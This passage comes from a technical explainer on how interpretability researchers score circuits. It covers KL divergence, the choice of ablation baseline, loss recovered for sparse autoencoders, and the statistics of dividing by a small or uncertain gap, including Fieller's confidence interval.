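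In the running example, the estimated effect depends strongly on where the slope is measured. Suppose the logit difference rises evenly from 0 to 2 as the input changes from corrupted to clean, so that the divergence falls from 0.328 to 0. Using the slope at the clean end gives an estimate of 0, while using the slope at the corrupted end gives 0.76, more than twice the true value. Averaging the two gives 0.38. Hanna and colleagues use five evenly spaced blends, which would give 0.25 here. This is too low partly because their last blend is the clean input itself, where the slope is 0.

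*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used KL to compare a model with a version of itself in which an adapter, a set of added weights, ran at reduced strength. Its main quantity, a difference in the similarity of attributions, depended on the number of steps. It was 0.06 with one step, with a confidence interval that included zero, 0.10 with two or three steps, and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven. One would expect this pattern from a strongly curved loss, but the check varied only the number of steps, so it can't separate the curvature of KL from that of the model.

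The flatness also causes trouble outside interpretability. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), which is about training a copy of a model from its outputs, argues that as the copy approaches the original, the gradient of KL becomes small compared with the gradient of the summed absolute differences between the two models' logits. Absolute differences have a sharp corner at zero. Their slope is undefined there, so they would not simply replace KL for attribution in the clean run.

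### Infinite values

If a patched run gives a probability of exactly zero to a token that has nonzero probability in the clean run, KL is infinite. Softmax probabilities are always positive in theory, but a computer can round them to zero, which is called underflow. Exponentiating a number gives zero below about −104 in 32-bit arithmetic and below about −745 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues got infinite KL values with Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and report underflow in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. They therefore left KL out of their main results. A single infinite value makes the average over all prompts infinite. In the recovery score, an infinite divergence for the corrupted run gives a perfect score to any patch with a finite divergence. If both divergences are infinite, the score is undefined.

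Software can usually avoid an infinite KL divergence by calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits rather than from probabilities. An extremely unlikely token then has a large negative log-probability instead of minus infinity. The KL divergence is finite but can still be very large, and a few such tokens may dominate it.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025), a study of models that process both text and images, encountered a different numerical failure. It used KL to set the noise level for the corrupted inputs, choosing for each model the level that brought the divergence from the clean run closest to 2. A useful side effect is that the models have similar denominators for KL recovery. For one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, only two noise levels were usable because the rest produced "not a number", the value that software returns for undefined calculations.

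### Why automated circuit discovery adopted KL

A program that searches for circuits must measure how far a reduced model has drifted from the full one. KL divergence does this without a list of right and wrong answers. According to Hanna and colleagues, this generality is why Arthur Conmy and colleagues recommended it in 2023, when they introduced the search method ACDC. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the signal from the corrupted prompt and permanently removes the connection if KL rises by less than a fixed threshold.

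In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a task that suits KL well. The model reads a string of random words that ends by repeating its first five, and must produce the word that followed them the first time. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with other random words, so there is no particular wrong answer whose score could be subtracted from the correct answer's.

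Bayat Makou and colleagues chose thresholds between 0.00025 and 0.0016 for five Pythia models. The circuits they used to choose these thresholds had divergences of 0.24 to 0.50, at least 150 times the threshold, because the threshold limits only the divergence that each removal adds, and the search removes hundreds or thousands of connections. Over all 75 circuits in the main experiment, the mean KL ranged from 0.21 to 0.71. If the full model were certain of the right word, a KL of 0.21 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of 81%, and a KL of 0.71 would mean 49%. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mean KL "faithfulness", so a lower value is better in their study, and they don't divide it by any gap.

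Because KL divergence is flat near the original output, whether this kind of search keeps a connection can depend on how much earlier removals have already changed the circuit's output. In the running example, a removal that lowers the logit difference from 2 to 1.7 adds 0.005 to the divergence, while one that lowers it from 1.3 to 1 adds 0.036, about seven times as much.

ACDC can also discard harmful components. Once the search has removed some helpful connections and lowered the logit difference from 2 to 1.7, removing a harmful connection worth 0.3 brings it back to 2 and lowers KL, so ACDC will discard that connection. Such canceling errors could explain a result Hanna and colleagues found on a task in which the model completes phrases such as "diamonds, and other". Integrated gradients with KL found a 2,000-connection circuit that fully recovered the model's performance, which no circuit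 chosen by actual patching effects did. Hanna and colleagues warn that the circuit may have done this by leaving out important components that hurt performance.

### When the choice makes little difference

Wu and colleagues reached qualitatively the same conclusions with KL as with differences in logits or probabilities. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compared KL with a simpler measure they call circuit error, the share of prompts on which a circuit's output differs from the full model's. They report that the two were highly correlated in all their experiments, though they give no coefficient. Because of this correlation, they put circuit error in the main text and KL in the appendix.

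Their averages over circuits found on resampled data mostly bear this out:

| Model and task | Data | Circuit error | Reported KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, year completion | Resampled prompts | 0.21 | 0.0000007 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | Resampled prompts | 0.66 | 0.0000055 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | Resampled prompts | 0.80 | 0.0000161 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Resampled prompts | 0.11 | 0.0000012 |
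| GPT-2 small, IOI | New datasets | 0.03 | 0.0000472 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | Resampled prompts | 0.08 | 0 |

The two measures rise together for Llama. In another comparison, on an instruction-tuned version of the same model, changing the ablation method raised the circuit error on year completion from 0.20 to 0.41 and increased KL about ninefold. GPT-2 small is the exception, since its circuit error on IOI fell from 0.11 to 0.03 while KL rose almost fortyfold. On verb agreement, its KL was zero even though 8% of the outputs differed, which is impossible if both measures are exact and compare the same outputs.

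The KL values are also surprisingly small. A mean divergence of 0.0000161 limits the average change in any token's probability to about 0.3 percentage points, which could hardly change the model's answer on 80% of prompts. The reported values are probably on a different scale, for example averaged over the vocabulary instead of summed. If so, they can still be compared within one model, but not with the 0.21 to 0.71 that Bayat Makou and colleagues report.

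A high correlation over many circuits also doesn't guarantee that KL will identify the better of two similar ones, as Geng and colleagues showed by comparing circuits of equal size.

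## Reference points: what counts as zero and as full performance

The scores so far have all treated the intact model as full performance. For zero they have used a corrupted run or an empty circuit, whose value depends on what the researcher substitutes for the ablated activations. The same substitutes stand in for everything outside a circuit, so they also affect the circuit's own result. Subtracting the two-point score from 1 puts the two effects side by side:

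1 − score = (m(G) − m(C)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

The numerator is the damage from ablating everything outside the circuit (the circuit's shortfall), and the denominator is the damage from ablating everything (the gap). A harsher ablation usually increases both, so the score can rise or fall.

In the running example, the full model has a logit difference of 2. Suppose the circuit contributes 1 and the components outside it together contribute the other 1. The ablated components then contribute 0 if their activations come from a prompt with a third name, and −1, in favour of the wrong name, if their activations come from a prompt with the two names swapped.

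| Source of the ablated activations | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Two-point score | One-point score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third name | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Swapped names, effects add up | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Swapped names, circuit suffers less | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Swapped names, circuit suffers more | 2 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.38 | −0.25 |

When effects are additive, swapping the names doubles both the shortfall and the gap, so the two-point score stays the same. The one-point score drops to zero because its denominator doesn't change. In the third row, the circuit does worse than it did with a third name, yet its two-point score is higher.

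If every ablated activation is replaced with a constant, the empty circuit gives the same output on every prompt. Its mean logit difference is therefore 0 on any set of IOI prompts where each pair of names appears equally often in both roles, whatever the constants are. The choice of constants can then change the normalized score only by changing the circuit's own logit difference. With probability, KL divergence or cross-entropy loss, the empty circuit's score also depends on the constants, because its fixed output can be anything from a reasonable guess to a confident error.

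### What each ablation value removes

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including the part of its output that is the same on every prompt. Zero is usually an arbitrary value for an activation. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that it is meaningful if the model was trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. But they expect such models to spread the same computation over many components, which makes them harder to interpret. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, avoids zeros because a drop in performance could then mean either that a connection mattered or that the model had received an input unlike anything it normally sees.

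Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across a set of prompts and removes what varies, so its effect depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over IOI sentences still carries the information that a name comes next, while an average over ordinary text does not. The number of prompts also matters. Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the IOI circuit rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. Li and Janson faced an extreme case because their prompts differed in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average would have been that prompt's own activation, so they pooled the late positions.

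An average can also be a value that the component never produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists this among the objections of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing, a stricter test described below. The paper still uses mean ablation, partly because causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy, and argues that the loss in faithfulness is tolerable.

Resampling replaces an activation with a real one from another prompt, chosen at random or paired with the original. This keeps each activation within its normal range, but it inserts information about the other prompt. Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and gives a different answer to each with a probability of 100%. Without any information about the input, the model should give each answer a probability of 50%, and the KL divergence from its normal output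 would be 0.69. With the activation from the other input, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the divergence is infinite.

Miller and colleagues found that the choice of ablation changed the zero point for Pythia-2.8B on a task of recalling whether an athlete played football, basketball or baseball. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the rate for guessing. With activations from an athlete in a different sport, it was 0%, because the ablated model named the other athlete's sport. If the full model were always right, a circuit with 60% accuracy would have a two-point score of 0.40 on the scale that starts at 33% and 0.60 on the one that starts at 0%. In practice, the circuit's own accuracy also depended on the ablation, and fell to 0% with resampled activations. The circuit was proposed only to locate where the model recalls the sport, so this result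 doesn't refute the original work.

Gaussian noise removes an uncertain amount of information. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still find the right answer with slightly less noise than the original factual-recall study used. In Zhang and Nanda's factual-recall experiments on GPT-2 XL, the peak effect at the subject's last token was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement, whichever output measure they used. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave more concentrated effects than noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate them.

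Li and Janson measured how much the choice matters for single components. They ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and recorded the KL divergence from the intact model. They also proposed the optimal constant in the last row, which is trained to do as little damage as possible.

| Replacement value | Mean KL divergence | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
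|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Random IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Paired prompt with unrelated names | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

No division is involved, so these differences come entirely from the ablation value. The average effect is about 17 times larger with zeros than with optimal constants. A few components strongly influence the averages, though. For the median component, the effect with the optimal constant is 89% of the effect with a paired prompt, even though the corresponding averages differ more than eightfold.

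### The IOI circuit under other ablations

The published 87% for the IOI circuit is a one-point score, so its denominator doesn't depend on the ablation. Any change Miller and colleagues found when they re-evaluated the circuit in 2024 therefore had to come from the circuit's own logit difference.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, each at particular token positions, but had tested it by ablating whole heads, with means computed from about seven prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues varied these choices:

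- Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
- Resampled activations gave lower scores than means. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated heads but not when they ablated connections.
- Ignoring the token positions in the circuit's description gave lower scores.

The circuit scored above 100% under some combinations and below 0% under others. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. This may be because ablating connections also cuts links between heads within the circuit, and some of those links had been reducing the logit difference. Miller and colleagues also found that scores depended on how they averaged over prompts.

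Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a circuit that completes Python documentation in a small four-layer model. When they ablated connections, the circuit did much better with mean activations than with resampled ones. The researchers who discovered the circuit had ablated whole components with resampled activations. Miller and colleagues think those researchers might have trusted the circuit more if they had tested its connections with means, or less if they had used resampled activations.

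These results are from 2024 and concern small models. The 87% figure is weak evidence that the IOI circuit contains 87% of the mechanism, because it could have been above 100% or below 0%. The results don't show that the circuit is wrong.

### Loss recovered

Loss recovered is a recovery score based on cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token.

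Researchers have used it with causal scrubbing, a method Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 to test detailed explanations of a circuit. The method replaces activations with others that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. For example, if a component supposedly detects only whether a number is even, its activation on one even number should work for any other. A rise in loss counts against the explanation.

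The score is also standard for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. To check how much information the rewriting loses, researchers insert the reconstructed activation into the model and measure the loss again. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the score as

loss recovered = 1 − (patched loss − clean loss) / (zero-ablation loss − clean loss),

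so an autoencoder that always outputs zeros gets 0%.

Suppose that the clean loss is 3.0, the patched loss is 3.3 and the zero-ablation loss is 10. The autoencoder then recovers 1 − 0.3/7 = 96% of the loss. If replacing the activation with its mean gives a loss of 5, the autoencoder recovers only 1 − 0.3/2 = 85% against that baseline. In both cases, patching raises the loss by 0.3, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 26%.

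An autoencoder's shortfall, unlike a circuit's, doesn't depend on the ablation value, so a harsher baseline enlarges only the gap and raises any score below 100%. It also brings scores closer together. A worse autoencoder with a patched loss of 3.6 would recover 91% against the zero-ablation baseline, 4 points less than the first autoencoder, but 70% against the mean-ablation baseline, 15 points less. The ranking stays the same because each baseline gives both autoencoders the same gap.

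An autoencoder that always output the mean activation would have a patched loss of 5. It would recover 0% of the loss against the mean-ablation baseline but 71% against the zero-ablation baseline, even though its output would carry no information about the text.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes the zero-ablation baseline, arguing that zeros can disrupt the model's handling of token positions and push later activations far from their normal range, which inflates the apparent effect of the ablation. It instead uses the mean over each batch of text, which it calls a harder baseline because the mean already supplies common features.

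*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) still uses zero ablation to define loss recovered, as does *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which computes it on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. This is harmless when comparing two autoencoders for the same layer, but it makes a figure such as 96% hard to interpret on its own.

### The garden-path circuits

The faithfulness score of 3.48 mentioned earlier comes from a study of garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one grammatical structure and then turn out to have another. For example, "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was too long", and "After the politician signed the bill" could be followed by a comma or "was". The study computed faithfulness from the logit difference between the two continuations.

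*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* reports two pairs of scores, 0.20 and 3.48 in the main text and 0.07 and 0.23 in an appendix. They look like two evaluations of the same circuits, but they come from different models:

| | Pythia-70m | Gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, "knew the song" type | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Faithfulness, "signed the bill" type | 3.48 | 0.23 |
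| Features in the two circuits | 155 and 65 | 179 and 182 |
| Features in each autoencoder | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Minimum effect for including a feature | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Layers left intact for free | Embeddings and layer 0 | Layers 0 to 2 |

The ablation value was the same for both models, and in both cases ratios were computed for each sentence and then averaged. The difference between 3.48 and 0.23 therefore doesn't come from the baseline, and there are too many other differences to attribute it to any one of them.

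The study ablated features by setting them to zero, which is much milder than setting an entire activation to zero. An autoencoder with all its features at zero still outputs a fixed vector. Because its features become active only when part of the activation differs from its average, setting them all to zero is closer to mean ablation. Two studies that both report "zero ablation" can therefore have very different zero points.

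The layers left intact also affect the scale. The study defines the empty circuit as having every feature ablated, so features in those layers count towards the circuit's score even if the search didn't select them. The study leaves these layers intact because many early features only detect particular words, and without them the model would have no information about what the sentence contains.

Hanna and Mueller, who led the study, think the score reached 3.48 because the circuit lacked many features that favor the misleading reading. When they included features with smaller effects, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many for them to label by hand.

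### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose choosing an ablation value by asking how well the model could have performed without the component. They distinguish two ways that replacing the component's activation can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing adds misleading information, either by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by creating a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

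Zeros, means and randomly resampled activations are all independent of the current prompt, so each deletes all the information the component carried about that prompt. If one does more damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing. Li and Janson conclude that the replacement that does the least damage gives the best measure of deletion.

This replacement can always be a constant. Fixing the component's activation at a gives the model an expected loss L(a). If the replacement is random but independent of the prompt, the expected loss is the average of L(a) over the possible replacements, which can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. The mean activation is the best constant if the rest of the model is linear and the loss is squared distance. Optimal ablation extends the idea to nonlinear models. The proof doesn't cover activations from paired prompts, which still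 depend on the current prompt and can carry useful information about it.

In practice, optimal constants did better than paired prompts for whole circuits too. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with 1,000 connections. When optimal constants replaced the activations outside the circuit, the KL divergence from the full model was 32% lower than with paired prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled activations.

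The constants also affected how well the circuit found by hand by Wang and colleagues compared with others. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than theirs. Under the other ablations, a search found smaller circuits with a divergence 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson argue that the handmade circuit probably contains the important components, so a test that makes it look so poor is likely to be measuring spoofing. This is plausible, but it assumes that the circuit is good enough to judge the test by.

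Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to corrupt the subject of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Their results show that the ablation value affects both parts of a recovery score: the probability that restoring layers brings back, and the gap between clean and corrupted runs that it is divided by. The right answer's probability averaged 30.6% in clean runs, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with optimal constants, so the gap was 18.3 percentage points with noise and 21.9 with constants. They then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. The highest recovery was 20.2% with noise and 42.6% with constants, while the average over a group of middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Most of the change came from how much probability the restored layers brought back, because the gap grew by only a fifth while one score doubled and the other fell by about three quarters.

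The main drawback is that the constants have to be trained. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The best constants for a circuit depend on which connections it contains, so a search that tests connections one by one would have to retrain the constants for every candidate circuit. This rules out ACDC and attribution patching, although methods that learn a circuit by gradient descent can train its constants at the same time.

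The trained constants may also do more than remove information. Li and Janson concede that the constants may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they consider this unlikely for complex tasks. And some activations may have no neutral value, if every possible value gives the rest of the model specific information.

Li and Janson report circuit damage as unnormalized KL divergence. A recovery score would need a second set of constants for the empty circuit, trained to make it perform as well as possible. An empty circuit gives the same output for every prompt, so at best it can match the average of the full model's output distributions. That would be a meaningful zero point because it is the performance available without using the prompt, but it could leave only a small gap between zero and full performance.

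### The top of the scale

Researchers who use the intact model as the reference for full performance must decide whether to compare a circuit with the model's own predictions or with the correct answers. Li and Janson imagine a model that computes nearly perfect answers and then adds random disturbances that leave its average loss unchanged. A circuit without the disturbances matches the model's score on correct answers but not its predictions. They prefer to compare predictions, partly because a circuit judged by correct answers can outperform the model by leaving out parts that the model needs for other text.

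The standard for full performance can also change when researchers modify the model. Senthil Kumar trains a small set of added weights to concentrate a behavior into fewer connections, and accepts a circuit if its accuracy is at most 5 percentage points below the modified full model's. This standard would be easier to meet if the training lowered the full model's accuracy, but the median difference from the original model's accuracy was zero. When Senthil Kumar used the original model as the standard, all 96 circuits still qualified on the validation data and 91 did on the test data.

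Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a different upper reference when they ablate a circuit to see whether the model needs it. Removing any large set of components does some damage, so they also ablate a random set of the same size and composition outside the circuit. They subtract the accuracy after ablating the circuit from the accuracy after the random ablation, and divide the difference by the intact model's accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 70% after the random ablation and 20% after ablating the circuit. The loss attributed to the circuit is (70 − 20)/80 = 0.63, compared with 0.75 if the drop were measured from the intact model. Using the random ablation as the reference adjusts for general damage, although the random set may itself contain components that matter for the task.

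### Different baselines, different questions

A common reply to these discrepancies is that different baselines measure different things, so their results need not agree. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the prompt finds components that represent the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that identify the landmark or recall its location. Neither set is wrong, and zeroing a component that served either purpose would affect the output.

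Miller and colleagues tested this idea on a transformer compiled from a short program instead of trained, so they knew its mechanism exactly. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its attention heads uses only the position information from its connection to the input, and this information is the same for every input of the same length. Replacing the connection's signal with one from another input of the same length therefore changes nothing, so the connection isn't part of the circuit under resampling. It is part of the circuit under zero ablation, because replacing the signal with zeros destroys the position information.

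Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods on this compiled model and another. They counted the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, although the methods used or approximated resampling, and none of the methods fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues instead counted the connections needed under resampling, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections rather than whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly, so the earlier failures were weak evidence of how well the methods worked.

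The same reasoning applies to IOI. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the choice between names. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* similarly reports that mean ablation gives more complete circuits than patching between prompts. One would expect this if the mean is taken over general text, because mean ablation then removes features that paired prompts share, which patching would leave in place.

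The reply doesn't cover every discrepancy, though. Averaging over 100 prompts instead of 20 changes the IOI score without changing the question. Noise that disrupts an early head's normal behavior doesn't define a useful question either. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to new languages, gives another example. With zero ablation, keeping only a comparison set of heads preserved Llama-3B's accuracy well in several languages, even though removing those heads did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The study suggests that zero ablation may have removed other heads that were interfering with the answer.

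Recent studies still differ in the main replacement they use. Senthil Kumar uses paired prompts, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses means and the two-point score. Li and Subramani use zeros, but they reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with means. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads under removal and two directions of patching, and reports how much the effects depend on the replacement.

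Whether a conclusion still holds after such a check can depend on the experiment as well as the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for backup heads, which take over when the usual heads fail. When it ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a backup head came above a non-backup head 60% of the time with zeros, 70% with Gaussian values, 69% with resampled activations and 75% with means. The study's new method, which accounts for how heads compensate for each other, ranked the backup head higher 94% to 97% of the time with all four.

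## Dividing by a small or uncertain gap

Even after a researcher has chosen an output measure and an ablation, the gap is still an estimate, averaged over perhaps a few hundred prompts. Another few hundred would give a slightly different value. The numerator of the recovery score is also an estimate, but an error in the gap does more harm because the score divides by it.

Suppose the true gap is 0.25 logits and a circuit restores 0.20 logits, for a score of 0.80. If the gap estimated from a sample of prompts is 0.1 logits too high, the score falls to 0.57. If the estimate is 0.1 logits too low, the score rises to 1.33. The two errors are the same size, but the two scores average 0.95, which is higher than the true score of 0.80.

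### Bias and standard error

Write N for the true numerator, m(C) − m(∅), D for the true gap, and r = N/D for the true score. The estimates from a sample of prompts are N + e and D + d, where e and d are sampling errors that average zero. Subtracting r from the estimated score gives an exact expression for its error:

(N + e)/(D + d) − r = (e − r·d)/(D + d).

If d is small compared with D, then 1/(D + d) is approximately 1/D − d/D², which is the start of its Taylor expansion. Write s(N) and s(D) for the standard errors of the two estimates and c for their covariance. Averaging over samples then gives

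bias ≈ (r·s(D)² − c) / D²

variance ≈ (s(N)² − 2r·c + r²·s(D)²) / D².

At a fixed true score, the standard error (the square root of the variance) grows as 1/D and the bias grows as 1/D², so halving the gap doubles the standard error and quadruples the bias. Carnegie Mellon University's *Approximations for Mean and Variance of a Ratio* gives the same formulas in terms of N instead of r. In this form, the bias contains the term N·s(D)²/D³ and the variance contains N²·s(D)²/D⁴. These powers apply when the gap shrinks while the numerator stays the same, for example because a milder ablation raises the empty circuit's metric, m(∅), but leaves m(C) − m(∅) unchanged.

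The examples in the rest of this section assume a true score of 0.8 and independent standard errors of 0.1 logits on the numerator and the gap. At a gap of 1.0, the score has a bias of 0.008 and a standard error of 0.13. These rise to 0.13 and 0.51 at a gap of 0.25, and to 0.36 and 0.85 at a gap of 0.15. The unnormalized effect has a standard error of 0.1 logits in all three cases.

The bias is usually the smaller problem. *Re-examining confidence intervals for ratios of parameters* (Ratsimalahelo, 2025) shows that the bias divided by the standard error can't exceed the gap's coefficient of variation, s(D)/D. The statistician William Cochran's rule is to ignore the bias if this coefficient is below 0.1, which means the gap is more than ten of its own standard errors from zero.

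More prompts also reduce the bias, since s(D)² and c fall in proportion to the number of prompts. van Kempen, van Vliet and Duin (1995), in *Fluorescence Ratio Imaging*, confirmed this with simulated measurements whose numerator and denominator both had a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. For these values the formula gives a bias of 0.04 with one measurement and 0.004 with ten, provided that the averaging comes before the division. (Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging doesn't remove the bias.)

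They also subtracted the estimated bias from the ratio, which worked well even with few measurements. This correction would work less well for a small gap, because it also divides by the estimated gap. In the opening example with a standard error of 0.1, the correction should be 0.13, but it would be 0.05 if the sample overestimated the gap by 0.1 and 0.59 if it underestimated the gap by the same amount.

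### Why the exact mean and variance do not exist

Averages over many prompts are approximately normally distributed, and a normal distribution gives some probability to values arbitrarily close to zero. The estimated gap is about ten times as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.0001 and 0.001, but the scores in the second range are about ten times as large. Each further tenfold step towards zero therefore adds about the same amount to the average size of the score. There are infinitely many steps, so the average size is infinite, and the score has no mean or variance.

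In the extreme case, where the true numerator and the true gap are both zero and their errors are independent, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, notes that the mean of many Cauchy-distributed values is exactly as variable as a single one, so averaging scores over repeated experiments wouldn't make them less variable. Using more prompts wouldn't help either, because it would shrink the errors in the numerator and the gap by the same factor and leave the distribution of their ratio unchanged.

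When the gap is many standard errors from zero, the missing moments don't matter in practice. With a gap of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.1, the estimated gap would be negative about once in 10²³ experiments, so the approximate bias and standard error describe the results anyone will see. With the same standard error, the estimate is negative 0.6% of the time at a gap of 0.25 and 7% of the time at a gap of 0.15. A negative estimate normally reverses the sign of the score.

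Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, puts the boundary at about four standard errors. The argument rewrites any ratio of two normal variables, apart from a shift and a change of scale, as (a + x)/(b + y), where x and y are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here b is the number of standard errors between the gap and zero, and a is

a = (N/s(N) − ρ·D/s(D)) / √(1 − ρ²),

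ignoring its sign, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If b is above 4 and a is below about 2.26, the ratio is itself approximately normal. With a larger a it can still be well behaved but skewed, as in the example with a gap of 1.0, where b is 10 and a is 8.

David Hinkley, who also worked on this distribution, objected in 1969 that the original ratio has five parameters but the rewritten one has only four. Marsaglia replies that tripling both variables leaves their ratio unchanged, so one of the five is redundant. He also notes that Hinkley later published a correction.

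### Correlated errors

Positive correlation between the numerator and the gap usually makes the score more precise. If a sample of prompts overestimates both by the same proportion, the errors cancel in the division. The term −2r·c in the variance formula accounts for this effect. If a circuit's score is negative, the same correlation makes the estimate less precise.

In patching experiments, errors in the numerator and the gap tend to be positively correlated, because both quantities subtract m(∅) and usually come from the same prompts. If the errors in m(C), m(G) and m(∅) were independent and equally large, the shared m(∅) alone would give a correlation of 0.5. The circuit often does unusually well on the same prompts as the full model, which would raise the correlation further.

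In the running example with a gap of 0.25, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the numerator and the gap lowers the standard error of the score from 0.51 to 0.37, and a correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 0.24. At 0.8, the approximate bias and Marsaglia's a are both zero, because an error in the gap then comes with a numerator error that is on average 0.8 times as large, which matches the true score of 0.8.

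In Marsaglia's worked example, the numerator has mean 30.5 and standard deviation 5, the denominator has mean 32 and standard deviation 4, and their correlation is 0.8. The ratio is nearly normal with a standard deviation of 0.096. Ignoring the correlation in the variance formula would give a standard deviation of 0.20. A researcher who combines separate error bars for the numerator and the gap as if they were independent can overstate the uncertainty by a factor of two.

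### Fieller's interval

Edgar Fieller found a way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio without needing its mean or variance. To test whether the true score could be some value r, consider the estimated numerator minus r times the estimated gap. If r is the true score, this difference has a true value of zero. It is also normally distributed, because it involves no division. The 95% interval consists of every r for which the difference lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. (With few prompts, a slightly larger value from the t distribution replaces 1.96.)

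Write N̂ and D̂ for the estimates. Squaring the condition gives

(N̂ − r·D̂)² ≤ 1.96² · (s(N)² − 2r·c + r²·s(D)²),

which is a quadratic inequality in r:

(D̂² − 1.96²·s(D)²)·r² − 2·(N̂·D̂ − 1.96²·c)·r + (N̂² − 1.96²·s(N)²) ≤ 0.

With a gap of 1.0, and supposing that the estimates happen to equal the true values, N̂ is 0.8, D̂ is 1.0, c is 0 and 1.96²·0.1² is 0.0384. The inequality becomes

0.9616·r² − 1.6·r + 0.6016 ≤ 0,

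and it holds for r between 0.57 and 1.09. The upper limit is further from 0.8 than the lower one, because underestimating the gap changes the score more than overestimating it.

With a gap of 0.25, the numerator is 0.20 and the coefficient of r² falls to 0.0241. The interval runs from 0.02 to 4.14, so the data are compatible with a circuit that restores almost none of the gap and with one that restores about four times the gap. The lower limit is just above zero because the numerator is two standard errors from zero. With a gap of 0.20, the interval runs from −0.20 to 40.6.

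When the measured gap is below 0.196, it is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero and the coefficient of r² is negative. The parabola opens downwards, so the inequality holds outside the two roots instead of between them. With a gap of 0.18, the interval contains every number except those between −8.26 and −0.36, because the data can't determine the sign of the gap. A tiny positive true gap would give a very large positive score, and a tiny negative one would give a very large negative score, so only some moderate values conflict with the data. With a gap of 0.15, the quadratic has no roots and the inequality holds for every r, so the interval contains every number.

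von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show all three cases in one picture. They plot the estimated gap on the horizontal axis and the estimated numerator on the vertical axis, so that the score is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Around the point they draw an ellipse whose size and tilt reflect the standard errors and the correlation. The slopes of all the lines from the origin that touch the ellipse form Fieller's interval. If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, the slopes are bounded. If it crosses the axis, some of these lines are vertical or nearly so, and the slopes run off to infinity in both directions. If it contains the origin, every line touches it.

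Correlation changes the width of the interval, but whether the interval is bounded depends only on the gap and its standard error. At a gap of 0.25, a correlation of 0.8 narrows the interval from 0.02–4.14 to 0.04–1.56.

A cruder method is to calculate separate 95% intervals for the numerator and the gap, then take the lowest and highest ratios they allow. With a gap of 1.0, this gives 0.51 to 1.24. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that the resulting interval contains the true score at least 90% of the time. This method doesn't require the correlation between the numerator and the gap, but the interval is wider than necessary.

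### The delta method and the bootstrap

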